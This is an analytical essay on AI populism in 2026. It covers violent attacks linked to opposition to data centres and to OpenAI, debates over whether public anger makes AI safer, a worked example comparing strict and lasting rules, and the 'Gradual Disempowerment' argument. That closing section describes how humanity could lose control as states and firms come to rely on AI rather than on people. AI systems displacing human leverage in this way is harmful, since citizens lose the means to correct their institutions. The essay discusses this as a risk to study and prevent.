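Shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April, someone fired 13 rounds at the front door of Indianapolis City-County Council member Ron Gibson and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The gunfire woke Gibson and his eight-year-old son but did not injure them. Less than a week earlier, Gibson had spoken in favour of a data centre proposed for his district, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Indy police, FBI investigating shots fired at City-County Council member's home*. A city commission had recently approved the project. Local police and the FBI opened an investigation, and Indy Politics reports that the authorities and Gibson described the shooting as a targeted attack.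 Opposition to data centres was already widespread in the county, but according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026), this was the first time it had turned violent. Gibson said he still supported the project.

At about four in the morning on 10 April, a Molotov cocktail set fire to a gate at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Less than an hour later, prosecutors allege, the man who threw it tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. No one was injured in either incident. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, says police at the headquarters found Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with kerosene and a document that called for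 the killing of AI executives and investors. The federal complaint alleges he had travelled to the city to kill the head of a major AI company. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026), the complaint also says he opposed AI and wrote of "our impending extinction".

Moreno-Gama faces two federal charges, one over an unregistered firearm and one over explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison. In May he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. His lawyer says Moreno-Gama had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI and was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. In June police were looking for a possible accomplice, a woman who had phoned his hotel,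 according to Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. In July a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026). No court had yet ruled on his guilt or motives.

Some commentators counted a shot fired from a car near Altman's home on 12 April as a second attack on him. Police arrested two people for negligently discharging a firearm. OpenAI told Fox News that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated his home was the target.

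### AI populism and leverage

In *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), on her site jasmi.news, Jasmine Sun writes that she doesn't know what motivated that week's attacks, but she places them within a wider mood she calls AI populism. People who share it see AI as an elite political project to be resisted, as well as a normal technology. They think out-of-touch billionaires are forcing AI on an unwilling public to cut jobs and watch people. They care little whether ChatGPT is useful or driverless cars prevent some accidents, because they object to the social change that comes with these products.

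Sun's friends in the AI industry tell her that bans on data centres are foolish because companies will build in other countries instead. She thinks they are probably right that companies will do this, but that they miss the point. Most people don't know anyone who works at an AI company or on AI policy and have no real influence over the technology. "When people feel disempowered, they grasp at whatever leverage they can get," she writes. The local votes on data centres fit this description.

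No study has tested this claim directly. A good test would compare people who have an official way to influence AI with similar people who don't, and see which group turns to more disruptive tactics. Sun also groups together obstruction, cancel culture and terrorism, which have little in common, as what politics looks like once people have lost faith in democratic institutions. But the people of Trenton and Sunbury organised, voted and won, so they evidently still expected elections to work, at least locally.

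Anger can also come simply from losing income. Sun quotes the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who argues in *The Technology Trap* that people's attitudes to a technology depend on how it affects their incomes. Telescopes let astronomers do something new and took few people's jobs, while power looms replaced hand weavers, who fought the looms. If Frey is right, giving an illustrator a vote on AI policy would not make her much less angry about losing her work.

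### Was the backlash overstated?

In December 2025 the journalist Eric Levitz wrote in Vox that the backlash against AI was overstated. Polling from that month supports him, since few Americans put AI among their main political concerns.

Levitz's view was less accurate as a forecast for 2026. By October the share who did had tripled to about one in five, and in November voters opposed data centres in almost every local ballot measure. A politician who relied on his view would have been badly prepared for a vote in Ohio. It fits the congressional elections better, since prices and the president mattered far more to voters than AI did.

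### How anger could make AI safer

Regulators need allies when they take on a rich industry, and an angry public can supply them. State legislators kept passing AI laws after Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them, which would have been harder if their voters had opposed those laws. In February 2026, people in Washington told Sun that policymakers were mostly too paralysed to act. By late March she saw policymakers scrambling to write an AI agenda, and labour unions, environmentalists and social conservatives drawing up plans. This is one writer's impression, and these groups have their own priorities, so they may not support a rule against models that could help someone make a pathogen.

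Public anger might also encourage employees to object to their companies' plans. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military, and the company decided not to renew the contract. Employees can therefore change what a company does, but that protest began inside Google, and there is no good evidence that employees of AI companies speak up more when the public is angry.

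Public anger may also give AI companies more reason to prevent accidents, because a company that people already distrust can expect more lawsuits, lost customers and harsher laws after one. Sun cites an OpenAI policy paper from the spring of 2026 as a sign of the changing mood. The paper raised the idea of higher corporate taxes and a 32-hour working week, and criticised the concentration of wealth in companies like OpenAI. A company gives up very little by publishing such a paper. The promise that Altman and Amodei made in September, to give outside evaluators lasting access to their systems, would be more significant if they keep it. But both men had other reasons to make it, so it is weak evidence that public pressure works.

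Anger also makes it harder to admit a mistake. American aviation deals with this problem by letting pilots report errors confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties. If every incident an AI company discloses leads to public fury, managers may disclose fewer. A legal duty to report incidents would help, provided the penalty for hiding one is worse than the embarrassment of reporting it.

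The best-documented effect of public anger is that local opposition delays the building of data centres. Delay improves safety only if somebody uses the time, for example to develop better tests or pass a law. It could also harm safety if companies short of computing power cut safety research to protect products that bring in money, but there is no evidence about which they would cut first.

### How anger could backfire

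People may demand rules that do little about AI's worst dangers. The votes on data centres did not restrict the training of models, and the Swiss AI assembly proposed more about work than about losing control of AI. These priorities are reasonable, since losing a job is a real harm. But legislators have limited time, and once they have acted on electricity prices, they may feel that they have dealt with AI.

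Germany's nuclear phase-out shows that a popular safety measure can cause deaths. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, the German government sped up the closure of its reactors, with strong public support. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that fossil-fuel power stations replaced much of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The public was responding to the danger of a nuclear accident, which was easy to picture, and overlooked the less dramatic danger of air pollution.

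Party polarisation is a second risk. Worry about the pace of AI is common in both parties but already stronger among Democrats. Climate change shows how a shared concern can become partisan. In 1997 about half of both Democrats and Republicans told the polling company Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans.

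Once a safety rule is associated with one party, the other has a reason to repeal it. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, as his party's platform had promised. Executive orders are unusually easy to undo, so a law would probably have lasted longer.

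Violence could discredit people who had nothing to do with it. In the headline of a report by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), Fortune called the man accused of attacking Altman's home an "AI doomer", a common and often mocking name for people who expect AI to destroy humanity. Sun reports that he had joined an online chat group of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt training of the most powerful models. She says that most people in AI safety, including some of Altman's harshest critics, condemned the attack. She doesn't blame safety writing for the violence, but she thinks violence is an expected consequence of the more inflammatory rhetoric.

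Research on other movements is mixed. The political scientist Omar Wasow found in 2020 that nonviolent civil rights protests in the 1960s made nearby white voters more likely to vote Democratic, while violence by protesters moved white voters towards the Republicans. But in experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that radical tactics by one faction of a movement increased support for a more moderate faction, which looked more reasonable by comparison. Neither study concerned a lone attacker. Support for regulating AI was higher in October 2026 than before the attacks, so the attacks don't seem to have hurt the cause much. No poll has measured whether the attacks changed what people think of safety researchers.

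Those researchers may suffer more from their association with the industry. Some of them work for AI companies, and Sun finds that many people lump Anthropic and OpenAI together as "Big Tech", despite any differences on policy. She also recalls that when she told people in AI safety in early 2025 that she was interested in AI's effect on jobs, they replied that they didn't worry much about "short-term harms". Someone who has just lost her job could reasonably conclude that such people are not on her side. But Americans trusted independent experts to regulate AI more often than they trusted any other group, so a researcher who leaves a company may gain credibility.

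Restrictions may also push work abroad, as Sun's friends expect, though nobody has counted how often this happens. If a company trained the same model in a country with weaker oversight, the restriction would have made people less safe. Where a model runs matters less if the company must still obey the laws of the countries where it sells.

Finally, people who distrust AI may refuse it where it would protect them. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they also saw it outperform a human forecaster. If patients reacted this way, a hospital might have to give up a tool that catches cancers its doctors miss. But the experiments measured reactions to errors, not political anger, and there is no evidence yet that AI populism has kept protective systems out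 of use on a large scale.

### Should safety advocates build a movement?

In his 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues against building a mass movement for AI safety. He expects that its founders would soon lose control of it, because most members would care more about jobs or data centres than about catastrophic risk. He also expects the movement's demands to become less precise, the industry to organise against it, and safety experts to lose some of their standing with policymakers, who would come to see them as one more pressure group. The German reactors are a good example of his concern.

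Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, made the opposite case in 2023. In *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public*, she argued that the field had neglected public campaigning in favour of technical research and quiet influence over companies and officials. Outsiders can ask openly for a pause, which people who depend on an AI company's goodwill may hesitate to do. Some advocates have gone further and made public consent part of their demands. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses humans until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a scientific consensus that it is safe.

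The two sides disagree partly about whether anyone still has this choice. Leicht's advice makes most sense if the public will stay quiet unless safety advocates stir it up. Sun thinks that the time for careful messaging has largely passed, and that most people who argue about AI will care mainly about how it affects their existing political aims. The events of 2026 support her on this. Safety advocates did not organise most of the campaigns against data centres, and could not have stopped them by staying out of politics. Leicht's warnings remain useful as advice about which allies to choose and which demands to endorse.

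Sun sees only one peaceful way out, apart from a worse disaster that distracts everyone. She wants a "grand bargain", a major policy plan that addresses the public's main fears about AI and redistributes the gains, though she admits she doesn't know what it would look like. It also requires gains to redistribute, and she worries that AI could be good enough to cause social and economic havoc but not to cure cancer or produce rapid growth. Even if the money existed, the French carbon tax suggests that many people wouldn't believe they would receive it.

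### A strict rule or a lasting one

Some of this disagreement is about whether a strict rule that may not survive is better than a milder one that probably will. An invented example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a strict rule reduces the harm from AI by 80 per cent while in force, but has a 50 per cent chance of being repealed after each election. A milder rule reduces harm by only 60 per cent, but has a 10 per cent chance of repeal each time. The example covers three terms of government, with elections after the first and second, and assumes that nobody revives a repealed rule.

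| | First term | Second term | Third term | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the strict rule is in force | 100% | 50% | 25% | |
| Expected cut in harm, strict rule | 80% | 40% | 20% | 47% |
| Chance that the milder rule is in force | 100% | 90% | 81% | |
| Expected cut in harm, milder rule | 60% | 54% | 49% | 54% |

The milder rule does better on average, although it is weaker in every year that both are in force. But the averages assume that the danger is the same in each term. If 70 per cent of the danger instead falls in the first term and 15 per cent in each of the other two, the strict rule cuts total harm by 65 per cent (0.70 × 80 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.15 × 20) and the milder one by about 57 per cent. If the later terms share the remaining danger equally, the strict rule is better whenever more than about 52 per cent of the danger falls in the first.

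People who expect dangerous AI within a few years have some reason to accept an unpopular rule, while people who expect it later have more reason to build public support first. The two groups may recommend opposite strategies even if they agree about how voters behave.

Public anger can raise or lower the strict rule's average cut in harm. If anger made politicians afraid to repeal the rule, and the chance of repeal at each election fell from 50 per cent to below about 37 per cent, the strict rule would be the better choice even if the danger were spread evenly. But if angry voters also insisted on aiming the rule at the wrong risks, so that it cut harm by 60 per cent instead of 80, a 37 per cent chance of repeal would leave an average cut of only about 40 per cent. Steady support from both parties is worth more than intense support from one, because the rule has to survive a change of government.

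Nobody knows how often AI safety laws are repealed, because few have been through even one election. The sum also treats harm as adding up over the years. If one catastrophe could end everything, a rule that fails in the second term might do no good for people who would have lived in the third. The benefit of starting early then depends entirely on what politicians do with the time.

### When a state no longer needs its citizens

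So far public support has mattered because it helps keep safety rules in place. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, implies another reason it matters. The paper argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power, because the institutions that now depend on people would no longer need them.

Governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and laws, and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and the police. Citizens can therefore also influence a government by striking, refusing to pay taxes or disobeying orders. In the average OECD country, income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue, so a government that ruined its workers would soon be short of money.

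Suppose AI systems can do most jobs more cheaply than people. Each employer that replaces its workers acts sensibly, and one that refuses may lose to its competitors. States face similar pressure from rival states. Over time, a government might collect most of its revenue from a few AI companies and use AI to run its offices and police its streets. A general strike that once would have halted the country would then do the government little harm. Elections could continue, but officials would risk less by ignoring the public and more by upsetting the companies.

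Kulveit and colleagues expect the same thing to happen in the economy and in culture, with each change reinforcing the others. Companies that no longer need human workers could use their wealth to influence politics, and AI systems that produce most of what people read could make the change seem natural. In the worst case, people would permanently lose the ability to get even what they need to survive.

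On this view, the public's loss of power is itself a safety failure, even if no model ever helps to start a pandemic. The self-appointed agency in the hypothetical case would have prevented one disaster while setting an example for another. Sun's point about leverage also becomes more urgent, because much of people's current leverage may not last. Votes on data centres could remain effective for longer than strikes, since AI companies will still need land and electricity when they no longer need many workers. But local voters hold that power under state law, and a legislature can take it away.

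Some historical evidence supports the argument. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites gave ordinary people the vote in the nineteenth century largely because they feared revolution. Many states that rely on oil revenue, and so need little from their citizens, are authoritarian. But in a 2011 study that followed countries over many decades, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic.

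The main objection is that people don't need to be useful to keep their power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote and own property. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, citizens could also use them to monitor the government, notice early if they were losing influence, and organise against it. Well-informed voters would then seem unlikely to let themselves become powerless.

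Kulveit and colleagues can answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on their children's labour, and that the best AI advice may go to whoever can pay for it. People might also see the danger but be unable to stop it, because any country that held back would fall behind its rivals. These replies show that the loss is possible, but not that it is likely. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. If states that live on AI revenue follow the same pattern, much depends on how strong their democratic institutions are before the money arrives.
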